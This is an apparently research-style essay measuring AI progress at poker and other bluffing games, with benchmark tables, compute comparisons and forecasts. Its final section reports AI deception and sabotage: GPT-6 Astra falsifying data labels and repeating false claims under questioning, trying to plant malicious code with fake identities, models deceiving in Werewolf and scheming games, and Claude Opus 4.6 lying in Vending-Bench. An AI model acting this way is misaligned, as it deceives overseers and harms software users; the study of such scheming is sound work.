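By 2019, specialised programs had beaten professionals at two-player and six-player no-limit hold'em. A few years later, researchers began testing general language models at the two-player game. These models had picked up the rules and some strategy from books, forums and other text, without being built for poker, so their results show how fast poker skill can grow as a by-product of general progress.

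In 2023 the best-known model lost chips faster than a player who folds every hand. By early 2026 the best models lost about as much as a former computer champion had against the same opponent. None of the tests below included professional players.

### A common opponent

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested language models against a program made by GTO Wizard, a poker training company. "GTO" stands for "game-theory optimal", the poker term for equilibrium play. The program learned by self-play and, like DeepStack, calculates its strategy during the hand. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the winner of the last annual computer poker competition in 2018, by 19.4 bb/100 over 150,000 hands.

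Each language model played 5,000 hands, starting every hand with 200 big blinds. It received the cards, chip counts and betting history as text, and replied with an action and a sentence or two of explanation. It had no calculator or other tools. The researchers adjusted the results for luck with AIVAT, the method used for DeepStack.

| Player | Result in bb/100 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 |
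| GPT-4o | −64.9 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.4, longest reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.3, longest reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| Slumbot (2022 match) | −19.4 | 4.1 |
| Folds whenever possible | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| Acts at random | −284.9 | 15.1 |

GPT-4 lost more than twice as much as a player who folds whenever possible, and GPT-4o lost about as much as that player. (Provost and colleagues' detailed results put GPT-4o's loss at 60.9 instead of 64.9, which doesn't change the comparison.) The three best results in the table are too close to rank.

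About one-third of the improvement since GPT-4 came from letting models reason before they acted, and the rest came from a better underlying model. GPT-5.4 lost 57.5 bb/100 without reasoning and 17.8 with the longest reasoning setting. Reasoning also slowed play. GPT-5.3 averaged more than five minutes per hand, compared with about nine seconds for GPT-4.

GPT-5.3 lost slightly less than Slumbot, but the difference could easily be luck. The comparison is also indirect, because both played GTO Wizard's program rather than each other. If GTO Wizard improved that program after 2022, the language models faced a harder opponent than Slumbot did.

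### Misread cards and predictable bets

Language models sometimes misread the cards. In about 2% of hands, GPT-5.3 misjudged whether its two cards were of the same suit. It once described its queen of diamonds and nine of spades as suited, which would have made a flush more likely. With three fives, a six and a two on the table, GPT-4 counted five fives, though a normal deck has only four, and predicted a tie.

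These errors can explain only part of GPT-5.3's losses. The model made mistakes about suits in two hands out of every 100, so each mistake would have to cost 8 big blinds on average to account for the whole 16 bb/100. That is a lot for an error that usually makes a hand seem only slightly better or worse than it is.

GPT-5.3's bets also revealed too much about its cards. When its opponent raised before the flop, it re-raised only with its very best hands and called with nearly everything else. An observant opponent could fold to the re-raise unless it had a strong hand. A call showed that GPT-5.3 probably didn't have one of the best hands. Loki had a similar weakness in the late 1990s, when its raises usually meant strong cards.

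An equilibrium strategy avoids this by sometimes playing the same hand in different ways, and different hands in the same way. Provost and colleagues found much less of this mixing in the language models. The models seemed to look for the best action with the cards they held, without considering what they would do with other cards. Before betting, Pluribus worked out what it would do with every hand it could be holding.

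Some models also acted against their own reasoning. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied older and smaller models at limit hold'em and at Leduc hold'em, a much smaller form of poker used in research. In one hand, the small model Qwen2.5-3B had a ten and a three. It correctly reasoned that the hand was weak and that it should fold, but then it raised. Its reasoning gave no grounds for bluffing, though an opponent might have taken the raise for a bluff.

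Lin and colleagues had another language model grade 20 reasoning samples from each of five models on scales from 0 to 2. The table shows the models with the lowest and highest overall scores in limit hold'em.

| Model | Facts correct | Action matches reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.30 | 1.60 |
| o4-mini | 1.65 | 1.88 |

The gap between reasoning and action was fairly small, even in the weaker model. The two models differed much more in how often they got the facts right. GPT-4o made factual errors too. It called a king and a ten a weak hand and recommended folding, although the hand had about a 60% chance of winning.

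Lin and colleagues tried to correct these faults with training. They first showed a model about 5,000 expert decisions with explanations, then rewarded it for choices that a regret-minimisation program favoured. Its explanations began to resemble an expert's, but its play was still not accurate enough to compete with the specialised programs. The researchers got better results by letting the model consult a poker solver, a program that calculates near-equilibrium play, though much of the skill then came from the solver.

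### What a small loss can hide

A model that loses little to GTO Wizard's program could still be easy to beat. Provost and colleagues explain this with rock-paper-scissors. The equilibrium strategy is to choose each option a third of the time. Someone who always plays rock will break even against it, because they win, lose and draw equally often. But anyone who notices the pattern can play paper and win every time. Similarly, until the opponent adapts, the bettor in the first section's example loses nothing by always bluffing or never bluffing.

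GTO Wizard's program does not adapt to its opponents, so it gains from actions that are wrong at any frequency, such as calling with a hopeless hand, but not from actions that the model only takes too often or too rarely. GPT-5.3's loss of 16 bb/100 is therefore an estimate of the least that a perfect opponent could win from it, and such an opponent could win much more.

The 2008 version of Polaris could have lost about ten times as much to its worst possible opponent as it lost to Cepheus. Slumbot may have a similar weakness because, like Claudico, it uses a simplified model with a limited choice of bet sizes.

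### Help from human experts

In May 2026, Li, Wang and Huang roughly halved the losses of three language models against the same GTO Wizard program by giving them detailed guidance, without retraining them (*PokerSkill*). The table shows results in bb/100, with standard errors in brackets.

| Model | Alone | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 (2.5) | −5.7 (2.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 (2.8) | −8.7 (6.4) |
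| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 (4.4) | −8.0 (2.9) |
| No language model | – | −13.2 (1.9) |

The researchers argue that language models know a lot about poker but often apply the wrong idea to the hand they are playing. For example, a model might correctly explain when to bluff, then bluff when the opponent is almost certain to call.

PokerSkill therefore uses an ordinary program to analyze each hand before the model sees it. The program reads the cards, which prevents the model from mistaking a weak hand for a strong one. It sorts the hand into one of 23 classes, matches the betting so far to one of about 60 patterns, and then selects the relevant advice. Before the flop, this advice includes tables of how often to raise, call or fold with each hand.

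The program also limits the model's options by giving each hand one budget for betting and another for calling. Every bet uses up some of the budget, and larger bets use more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a middling pair has a calling budget of 1.5 and a pot-sized bet uses 1. After the model calls one such bet, 0.5 remains, so the program would advise against calling another and could remove that option. This stops the model from making a series of calls that each look reasonable but together cost too much.

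GPT-5.5's loss of 5.7 bb/100 therefore does not measure its unaided skill. The guidance came from experienced players on the research team who had studied equilibrium play for years. PokerSkill does not run a solver during the game, but its tables and budgets contain much of what people have learned from solvers.

The last row of the table shows how much of the skill came from the rules. Without a language model, the program took the first action on its list of reasonable ones and lost 13.2 bb/100, the same as GPT-5.5 alone. Hand-written rules had failed to make Loki a strong two-player program, but they work much better when the people writing them can draw on decades of research into equilibrium play.

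With the guidance, GPT-5.5 lost 7.5 bb/100 less than the rules did by themselves, which is unlikely to be luck. The two Claude models' gains over the rules were smaller and could be luck. The rules-only player always took the first action, which is a crude way to use the rules, and a slightly better method might have closed some of the gap without a language model.

### Language models against each other

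Early public tournaments between language models were small. OpenAI's o3 came first of nine chatbots in a five-day event, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*, which also reported that the models struggled with bluffing and basic maths. The models played about 3,800 hands, too few to rank them reliably without adjusting for luck.

The data-science platform Kaggle held a much larger event in early 2026. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten models played 900,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em, with 20,000 hands between each pair. The organisers used duplicate deals to reduce the effect of luck. They divided play into 100-hand matches and showed both players' cards after every hand, so that the models could learn each other's habits. In ordinary poker, players don't have to show their cards when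 a hand ends in a fold, so bluffs often go undetected.

GPT-5.2 came first, winning 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), and was the only model to win most of its matches against every opponent. OpenAI's o3 came second with 29.7 bb/100, and xAI's Grok 4 came third with 27.1. GPT-5 mini lost 94.9 bb/100, more than a player would lose by folding every hand. Its losses raised the other nine models' results by an average of about 10.5 bb/100.

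GPT-5.2 won far more than the 5 bb/100 or so that strong professionals usually win, mainly because its opponents played so badly. Grok 4's record shows how misleading such results can be. It re-raised 57% of the time when its opponent raised before the flop, far more than any other model. This won a lot from weak opponents, including GPT-5 mini, but Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine rivals. Against GTO Wizard's program, it lost 60 bb/100, about as much as it would have lost by folding every hand. The two tests used different stack sizes and instructions, but those differences are probably too small to explain so large a gap.

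In *Poker Arena*, another tournament, Claude Opus 4.6 won $15,730 in tournament chips and finished first in 14 of 50 sessions, but it ranked only fifth of seven when researchers averaged its scores for nine skills, such as choosing bet sizes.

Poker professionals took part in the Kaggle event only as advisers and commentators. The organisers consulted them about the models' instructions, and Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* lists Doug Polk, who played against Claudico in 2015, among the livestream commentators.

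Newer models have since played on the same platform. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rated 28 models at two-player no-limit hold'em, using matches played up to 8 October 2026.

| Model | Elo rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 439 | 418 to 458 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 417 | 403 to 433 |
| GPT-5.5 | 412 | 396 to 431 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 379 | 367 to 392 |
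| GPT-5.2 | 363 | 351 to 375 |
| GPT-5.4 | 312 | 300 to 326 |

With a 76-point lead over GPT-5.2, GPT-6 Astra would win about 61% of their 100-hand matches. This is a substantial improvement, since GPT-5.2 had beaten each of its rivals in 57% to 76% of matches earlier in the year. GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.5 is much less certain and corresponds to winning about 54% of matches.

The ratings compare language models only with each other, so they do not show how GPT-6 Astra would do against people or GTO Wizard's program. GPT-5.5, playing without guidance, lost 13.2 bb/100 to that program, and GPT-6 Astra might lose somewhat less. The list also leaves out several of the strongest models of late 2026, including Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2.

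Progress at poker has been less steady than these leading models' results suggest. GPT-5.4 rated below the older GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.8 below Opus 4.6. A model's general ability can also be a poor guide to how well it bluffs. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked tenth of 39 models across all ten games on the platform, but 27th of 28 at poker. Nor does skill at one bluffing game guarantee skill at another. Gemini 3 Pro came eighth of ten in the earlier poker event, but first in the platform's Werewolf ranking.

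### Progress in under three years

Provost and colleagues found that OpenAI's models cut their losses against a superhuman program from 136 bb/100 with GPT-4 to 16 with GPT-5.3, two years and nine months later. That is 88% of the way to breaking even, but this somewhat overstates the progress, because GPT-4 could have covered more than half the distance by folding every hand. Measured from the loss that constant folding would produce, GPT-5.3 was about three-quarters of the way to breaking even.

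It is uncertain how close this is to professional level, because professionals have not played the same benchmark. The nearest comparison is from 2017, when four top specialists lost 14.7 bb/100 to Libratus, about as much as GPT-5.5 lost to GTO Wizard's program. This suggests that GPT-5.5 might lose no more than a professional would against an equilibrium player. But the two programs may differ in strength, and a professional playing GPT-5.5 could look for patterns in its bets and exploit them. GTO Wizard's program never adapts to its opponent, so GPT-5.5's results against it are weak evidence of how it would cope with a player who does.

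A match would settle the question, but Provost and colleagues point out that such matches can take weeks and that organisers have to pay top professionals enough to make up for the high-stakes games they miss.

Specialised no-limit programs took about nine to eleven years to go from novice to expert play. General language models have improved faster, but they had the considerable advantage of being able to learn from strategy guides and published solver results. These record what people had learned from methods that the builders of the specialised programs had to invent to find good strategies in such a large game. The language models' progress therefore shows how quickly a general system can acquire a skill that people have already mastered and explained. Discovering the skill for itself might take much longer.

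How long general models take to go from novice to expert play in poker is not yet known. If any model released by October 2026 could beat specialists, it took at most about three and a half years from GPT-4's release in March 2023; otherwise it will take longer.

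## The gaps compared in years and in computing power

By late 2026, AI systems had gone from novice to expert play in four of these games: limit and no-limit two-player poker, Stratego, and the tactical side of Diplomacy. This took 9 to 35 years, depending on the game and on which early program counts as the first novice. The last stretch, from losing to strong players to beating them, took three years or less in each game. During that stretch, computation rose several-fold in one game, and the cost of training fell by a factor of hundreds in another.

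| Case | Novice | Expert | Whole range | Last stretch | Computation at each end of the last stretch | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit hold'em, two players | 1997 | 2008 | 11 years | about 1 year | unknown | fair |
| No-limit hold'em, two players | 2006 to 2008 | 2017 | 9 to 11 years | under 21 months | 2 to 3 million core-hours, then 15 million | good for the end, poor for the start |
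| No-limit hold'em, six players | unknown | 2019 | unknown | unknown | 12,400 core-hours at the end | fair for the end |
| Stratego | 1990 or 2007 | 2025 | 18 or 35 years | about 2 years | $3 million to $4.5 million, then under $8,000 | good for the end, poor for the start |
| Diplomacy, choosing moves | 1988 or 2002 | 2022 | 20 or 34 years | 1 to 3 years | unknown | fair for the end, poor for the start |
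| Diplomacy, lying in conversation | 2022 | not shown | open after 4 years | – | – | poor |
| Werewolf in conversation | 2023 | not shown | open after 3 years | – | – | poor |
| Negotiation | 2017 | not shown | open after 9 years | – | – | poor |
| Poker, general language models | 2023 | not shown | open after 3 years | – | mostly undisclosed | fair for the start |

Liar's Poker and silent Avalon have no rows because nobody has measured a clear novice or a clear expert at either.

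The last stretches are much more alike than the whole ranges, but this may reflect how researchers schedule matches. Paying champions to play for weeks is expensive, so a team usually arranges such a match when it thinks it has a chance of winning, and if it loses narrowly, it comes back with a better program a year or two later. The last stretch therefore tends to begin when a program is already close to expert level.

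### Whether deception made games slower to master

Two-player poker went from novice to expert play in less time than chess, Go or StarCraft. If bluffing were especially hard for machines, games that depend on it should have taken longer than games that don't. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives about 49 years for chess, and AI Impacts gives more than 30 for Go. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives about 21 years, although the dates used, 1998 and 2018, are only 20 years apart.

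But programmers started on chess when computers were extremely slow, half a century before they started on no-limit poker. The next table lists the cases by starting date. Stratego and Diplomacy appear twice because each has two plausible starts. ImageNet, a yearly contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, is not a game, but *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats it in the same way.

| Start | Case | Does it involve deception? | Years to expert level |
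|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Chess | no | 49 |
| by 1987 | Go | no | over 30 |
| 1988 | Diplomacy moves, from the program Diplomat | yes | 34 |
| 1990 | Stratego, from the home-computer version | yes | 35 |
| 1997 | Limit hold'em | yes | 11 |
| 1998 | StarCraft | somewhat | about 20 |
| 2002 | Diplomacy moves, from the common framework | yes | 20 |
| 2007 | Stratego, from the program Invincible | yes | 18 |
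| 2008 | No-limit hold'em | yes | 9 |
| 2010 | ImageNet | no | 7 |

Cases that started at about the same time mostly took about the same number of years, whether or not they involved deception. Go, Diplomacy and Stratego all took 30 to 35 years if counted from around 1990. No-limit poker and ImageNet, which both started around 2010, took 9 and 7 years. Limit poker was an exception, taking about half as long as StarCraft, though StarCraft also involves some deception, since players hide armies and prepare surprise attacks.

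The starting dates in the table span 53 years, while the finishing dates all fall between 2006 and 2025. A case that started late and has already finished cannot have taken long, so much of the difference in length follows from the starting date. That date can be arbitrary. For ImageNet, it is the date of the first contest, although people had been writing programs to recognise images long before.

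Finishing dates are a better guide to difficulty, and they somewhat support the idea that deception was an obstacle. Programs passed the best humans at chess in 2006 and at Go in 2017, but didn't become experts at Diplomacy until 2022 and at Stratego until 2025. Researchers also had to invent new methods, because looking ahead as a chess program does fails when players can hide things. However, far fewer people worked on Stratego and Diplomacy than on chess and Go, and limit poker was finished only two years after chess. Deception may have delayed some programs by several years, but we can't tell from these dates how much of the delay was due to a lack of interest instead.

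The figures for the other games are also rough. The 1957 start for chess comes from an unsourced graph in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and another unsourced graph puts a machine above beginner level by about 1950. The 2006 end date is when the top program's rating passed the highest human rating. Counting instead to 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, would make the gap 40 years.

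Korzekwa's starting date for StarCraft relies on private conversations with people who write programs for it. The date is also for the original game, while AlphaStar, the program that marks the end of the period, played StarCraft II. AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0, but that player had finished only about 13th in the year's championship circuit.

### Counting doublings

Libratus used about 15 million core-hours and Pluribus 12,400, roughly 1,200 times fewer. The number of doublings from one to the other is

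log<sub>2</sub>(12,400 / 15,000,000) = −10.2.

The computation used therefore halved about ten times while the number of players rose from two to six. Brown and Sandholm estimate that computing Pluribus's strategy in advance would have cost about $144 at 2019 cloud prices.

The result depends somewhat on which core-hours the Libratus figure includes. Using only the 6 million for its precomputed strategy gives −9 doublings, and using all 25 million, including experiments, gives −11. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Libratus ran on 1,400 processor cores during play and Pluribus on 28, a change of −5.6 doublings.

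The university also reported that Libratus's 2017 match used about 600 of the supercomputer's nodes. If each node had 28 cores and ran continuously for 20 days, the match would have used about 8 million core-hours. This is close to the 6 million that Brown and Sandholm attribute to recalculation and overnight repairs, so the larger total for Libratus is plausible.

The table compares this change with three others. For PsOpti, it assumes that one processor spent a full day on a large calculation.

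| From | To | Change | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti, about 2002 | Cepheus, 2015 | 24 to 7.9 million core-hours | about +18 |
| Claudico, 2015 | Libratus, 2017 | 2 to 3 million, then 15 million core-hours | +2 to +3 |
| Libratus, 2017 | Pluribus, 2019 | 15 million to 12,400 core-hours | −10 |
| DeepNash, 2022 | Ataraxos, 2025 | $3 million to $4.5 million, then under $8,000 | about −9 (in cost) |

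Extrapolating from the first two rows in 2017 would have suggested that six-player poker needed far more computation than Libratus, and many experts expected this. Libratus planned to the end of a hand, and the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Life Isn’t Chess—Times Six* explains that the work this takes grows exponentially with the number of players. The experts were right about how much computation that method would need, but Brown and Sandholm stopped using it.

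In *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) estimate how much computing each change to their poker AI saved. Looking only part of the way ahead probably reduced the computation and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000. Giving less weight to the early, nearly random rounds of self-play made calculating the main strategy about three times faster, and a better way of skipping hopeless actions roughly doubled the speed again. These are informed guesses, because poker involves so much luck that testing each change separately would have taken too many resources.

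### What "effective" computation adds

A raw count of doublings treats an hour of computing in 2019 as equal to an hour in 2017, even if a better method gets much more out of it. Effective computation corrects for this. If a new program uses an amount C, and the old method would have needed m times as much to play equally well, then its effective computation is C × m. In doublings, the correction is simply added:

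effective doublings = log<sub>2</sub>(C<sub>2</sub>/C<sub>1</sub>) + log<sub>2</sub>(m).

During play, Pluribus used 5.6 doublings less raw computation than Libratus. If looking only part of the way ahead made Pluribus's search 100,000 times more efficient, that adds 16.6 doublings, so effective computation rose by about 11 doublings. This is consistent with Pluribus playing a much harder game.

The raw computation used for the precomputed strategy, by contrast, fell by 8.9 doublings, from 6 million core-hours for Libratus to 12,400 for Pluribus. The two speed-ups together made computation six times as efficient, a gain of 2.6 doublings, so effective computation still fell by about 6 doublings. Pluribus could use a strategy that took less computation because it relied on that strategy less. It usually recalculated from the second betting round onwards, while Libratus usually waited until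 the third.

Effective computation therefore explains the drop better than a raw count does, but it has no single value because m depends on the game. Looking only part of the way ahead, for example, saves much less with two players than with six. Nobody can measure m directly, because it depends on a comparison with an old method that often cannot play the new game at all. The value of m is also unknown until somebody invents the better method, so in 2017 nobody could have used effective computation to predict that six-player poker was two years away.

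AI researchers as a group give computing power more credit than the poker record would suggest. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers how much less AI would have progressed if the past decade had provided only half as much of one of five inputs. Respondents thought halving the fall in the price of computing would have slowed progress the most, and halving progress in algorithms or researchers' effort would have slowed it the least. But they were judging AI as a whole, the differences were modest, and so many answered 0% or 100% that some had probably misunderstood the question.

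### General language models

Companies rarely disclose how much computation they use to train their leading language models, so nobody outside them can count how many times it doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5. The research group Epoch AI publishes computation estimates for some models, as well as a Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The next table lists the models' index scores and their results against GTO Wizard's poker program. The index score for GPT-5.3 is for its coding version, GPT-5.3 Codex.

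| Model | Capabilities Index | Poker result in bb/100 | Estimated training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 129 | −65 | none given |
| Grok 4 | 147 | −60 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations (speculative) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 156 | −20 | none given |
| GPT-5.3 | 156 | −16 | none given |
| GPT-5.4 | 156 | −18 | none given |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 156 | −17 | none given |
| GPT-5.5 | 159 | −13 | none given |

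Models with higher scores lost less, but their losses did not fall steadily. Grok 4 scored 18 points higher than GPT-4o and lost almost as much at poker. Claude Opus 4.6 and its rivals scored another 9 points higher and lost about 40 bb/100 less. One model is not enough to tell whether poker skill improves suddenly once a model is capable enough, or whether Grok 4, which re-raised far too often, was just unusually bad at poker for its general ability.

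The few published estimates show that raw computation is as misleading a measure for language models as it was for Pluribus. Epoch AI puts GPT-5's training at 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about 3 doublings less than Grok 4's, yet GPT-5 scored slightly higher on the index, at 150. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored about the same as GPT-5 with an estimated 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, nearly 6 doublings less than Grok 4. The index scores are too uncertain to rank these three models, and the training figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative. Still, a gap of nearly 6 doublings would be hard to explain by errors in the estimates alone.

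Language models also use computation while they play. GPT-5.3 took more than five minutes per hand and GPT-4 about nine seconds, a difference of five doublings. Converting that into doublings of computation requires knowing the sizes of the models and the chips they ran on, which OpenAI has not published.

### Why the averages could mislead

Averaging the finished cases leaves out the slow ones. Using the latest plausible starts, limit poker, no-limit poker, Stratego and Diplomacy took 11, 9, 18 and 20 years, an average of 14.5. The four unfinished cases have been running for about 19 years between them. A simple way to include them is to assume that every case has the same chance of finishing in any given year, and to divide all the years so far by the number of finishes:

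(58 + 19) / 4 ≈ 19 years.

This assumption is crude, because a program that is close to beating experts is more likely to do so next year than one that is far behind. The estimate could also be too high, because a case counts as unfinished until someone shows that a program beats experts. A recent model might already be able to beat them at Werewolf or bargaining without anyone having arranged the match.

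Dozens of groups worked on poker but only a few on Stratego, so a year of poker research contained much more work. Dividing progress by the number of researchers would help correct for this, but nobody has counted them.

People who compare these games also choose the thresholds after seeing the results. For limit poker alone, the gap could be 11, 18 or about 32 years, depending on which programs mark the start and the finish. Each choice is defensible, so someone could pick 11 to argue that AI masters bluffing quickly, or 32 to argue the opposite. The safest conclusions hold for all three figures, such as that programs took at least a decade to master limit poker.

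The cases are not independent either. Brown and Sandholm noted in 2019 that every competitive hold'em program of at least the previous six years used a form of counterfactual regret minimisation. SearchBot applied a simpler, related method to Diplomacy. Sandholm worked on Claudico, Libratus and Pluribus, and Brown worked on Libratus, Pluribus and Cicero. If regret minimisation had appeared ten years later, several crossing times would probably have been longer.

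Statisticians can express this as a smaller effective number of cases. If n cases all have a correlation of r with one another, their average is as reliable as an average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent cases. Nobody knows r for these games, but if it were 0.5, the four finished cases would be worth only 1.6 independent ones. An average from so few cases says little about how long the next game will take.

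### What forecasters expected

Several people predicted these milestones in advance, which is a fairer test of foresight than fitting a pattern afterwards.

| Forecast | Expected date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in 2016: poker good enough to win the World Series | about the start of 2020 | Libratus in January 2017, Pluribus in June 2019 |
| Researchers in 2016: beating the best StarCraft II players | about mid-2022 | AlphaStar beat one strong professional in December 2018 |
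| Sandholm in 2017: six-player poker | not in his lifetime | Pluribus in June 2019 |
| Kokotajlo in 2021: expert Diplomacy | 2025 | Cicero in late 2022 |

The poker forecast in the first row comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers conducted in May and June 2016. The 37 who answered the poker question gave a median forecast of 3.6 years. If Pluribus counts as success, the median was off by about seven months.

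It is debatable whether Pluribus counts as good enough to win the World Series of Poker. It started every hand with the same number of chips, while tournament players have to adjust as their stacks grow and shrink, and are out when they lose everything. Even the best professional would need a lot of luck to win a particular World Series, and the question didn't say how a program could prove itself good enough to win one, which makes the target easier to meet.

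The wording of a survey can also move its answers by years. In the 2023 repeat, Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be better and cheaper than people at every task. Researchers asked for the year when the chance would reach 50% gave answers averaging 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for the chance in particular years implied 34 years. The 2016 survey averaged answers to both kinds of question, so its figure of 3.6 years for poker might have been noticeably different if it had used only one.

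Sandholm, who led the work on Libratus, made a worse forecast than the survey. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* reports that after Libratus won in 2017, he did not believe AI could play as well against more players. Two years later, he had helped build a program that could, and said, "I never would have imagined we would reach this in my lifetime."

Sandholm knew far more about poker programs than most of the people surveyed, and that may be partly why his forecast was worse. He knew how badly the existing methods scaled to six players. Some outsiders may have noticed only that poker programs were improving quickly and assumed they would continue to. But one expert's answer to one survey question is weak evidence that outsiders forecast better.

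In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, wrote *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of AI progress. In the story, AI systems learn to play Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, after developers combine a giant language model with game-playing methods and train it against large numbers of people online. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists Diplomacy among the few things the story got wrong. Kokotajlo had expected the advance to take around four years, but Cicero arrived about 15 months after he wrote the story.

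Kokotajlo has since added that Diplomacy came sooner than he expected, but in a way that generalised less. In his story, a general model learned the game on the way to becoming a useful assistant, whereas Meta built Cicero only for Diplomacy. General language models still made basic errors at Diplomacy in the 2025 tests. His date was therefore about three years too late for specialised programs and may have been too early for general ones, though nobody seems to have trained a leading model on Diplomacy in the way he described.

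In Collier's (2026) interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo also recalled that Cicero matched people only because they didn't know it was an AI. He thought people who knew could have talked it into giving up its resources. Later evidence suggests otherwise, at least for most players. In the 2024 games by Wongkamjan and colleagues, people knew they were facing copies of Cicero, and Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games.

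Most of these forecasts were too late, but the table includes a milestone only if AI has reached it or come close, so it leaves out predictions that were much too early. One of Kokotajlo's was that AI propaganda would become widespread and sophisticated by 2024. He told Collier that he had basically been wrong, though he was unsure how much propaganda goes unnoticed. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about the start of 2022, but those surveyed in late 2023 were still forecasting when that would happen.

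## Whether the games predict when AI could scheme competently

The games can help to forecast scheming only if skill at the games carries over to scheming. The two require some of the same abilities, but scheming also requires several that none of the games test. If AI still took as long to become competent at scheming as it took to go from novice to expert in the games, counting from early tests for scheming in December 2024, it would scheme competently sometime between December 2026 and December 2042.

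An expert at a game beats strong specialists. By analogy, a competent schemer would be an AI system that could pursue a goal its developers did not intend and reliably hide this from them, even when they tried their best to catch it. Researchers have no agreed test for this ability, so any forecast of when AI will reach it has a vaguer end point than a forecast for poker or Stratego did.

### Skills that games and scheming share

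To deceive someone deliberately, a player must understand that the other person can hold a false belief. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review the evidence that language models can do this. In a test by Thilo Hagendorff, a burglar asks where an expensive item is. GPT-4 consistently suggested pointing the burglar to the wrong room, while a GPT-3 model failed at even simple deceptions.

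Some researchers doubt that such results show real understanding. Psychologists test children with stories such as one about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and ask what someone who reads the label will believe is inside. When Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often answered as if the person couldn't see the popcorn. It might have memorised the familiar version. But Pi and colleagues later found that many of these errors disappeared when the story spelled out what a transparent bag lets people see. That suggests the models' difficulty was partly in working out what the person could see, rather than in reasoning about beliefs. All these tests used models that are now several years old.

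A deceiver also has to keep a false account consistent. A Werewolf who claims to be the Seer must stick to that story in every later discussion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes similar behavior in a simulated research task. The model occasionally falsified data labels, and when testers asked follow-up questions, it sometimes repeated the false claims or held back a correction.

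Deception also depends on timing. A spy in Avalon may let a mission succeed to look trustworthy later. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, GPT-6 Astra tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. In some runs it created fake identities, or made honest contributions first to build trust.

General language models seem to get better at deception as they become more capable overall, as Engels and colleagues found for Mafia. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) cites two other benchmarks with similar results. In OpenDeception, 11 models showed high rates of deceptive intent and success, particularly the larger ones. In BeHonest, larger models often lied strategically to win games such as Werewolf. If general ability also improves scheming, models should get better at scheming as they get better at deception in games.

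### The missing comparison

*Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (Pham, 2025) comes closest to connecting the two fields. It tested four models in two simple games. In Cheap Talk, one player sends another a message that does not itself affect the payoffs and need not be true. In Peer Evaluation, a model can deceive or confess.

When Pham told the models to scheme, most did so almost perfectly. Without that instruction, all four chose deception over confession every time in Peer Evaluation. The models that chose to scheme in Cheap Talk succeeded 95% to 100% of the time.

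Scores that high make it hard to tell a good deceiver from an excellent one. In addition, the victims were other language models, which had none of a developer's tools for checking what they were told. Pham's results therefore show that models will deceive each other in easy conditions, but they don't show that skill at such games predicts success against human overseers.

A search for a study that gave the same models both game-deception tests and scheming tests, and compared the results, found none. Such a study would have to separate deception from general ability, which probably improves both scores. Let r<sub>GS</sub> be the correlation between game deception and scheming, and let r<sub>GA</sub> and r<sub>SA</sub> be the correlations of each with general ability. The correlation that remains after allowing for general ability is

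(r<sub>GS</sub> − r<sub>GA</sub>r<sub>SA</sub>) / √((1 − r<sub>GA</sub><sup>2</sup>)(1 − r<sub>SA</sub><sup>2</sup>)).

Suppose that skill at deception in games and skill at scheming each have a correlation of 0.8 with general ability, close to the figure for hidden-role games in the tournament by He and colleagues. They would then have a correlation of 0.64 with each other even if they had nothing else in common. If researchers observed a correlation of 0.7, it would fall to 0.17 once they adjusted for general ability, so a developer would learn almost as much about scheming from ordinary ability tests as from Werewolf.

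The measures used in these games also need checking. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of language models playing Werewolf in Chinese, uses earlier research to choose which features of the dialogue to score. It notes that this research does not validate those features as measures of deception by language models.

### What the games leave out

The rules of these games allow players to lie. Developers mostly train their models to be honest with users, so a model that lies freely as a Werewolf might refuse to lie at work. It would presumably still have the skill to invent a convincing alibi outside a game, but that alibi would have to match real records. Claude Opus 4.6's claim in Vending-Bench to be a loyal customer did not have to.

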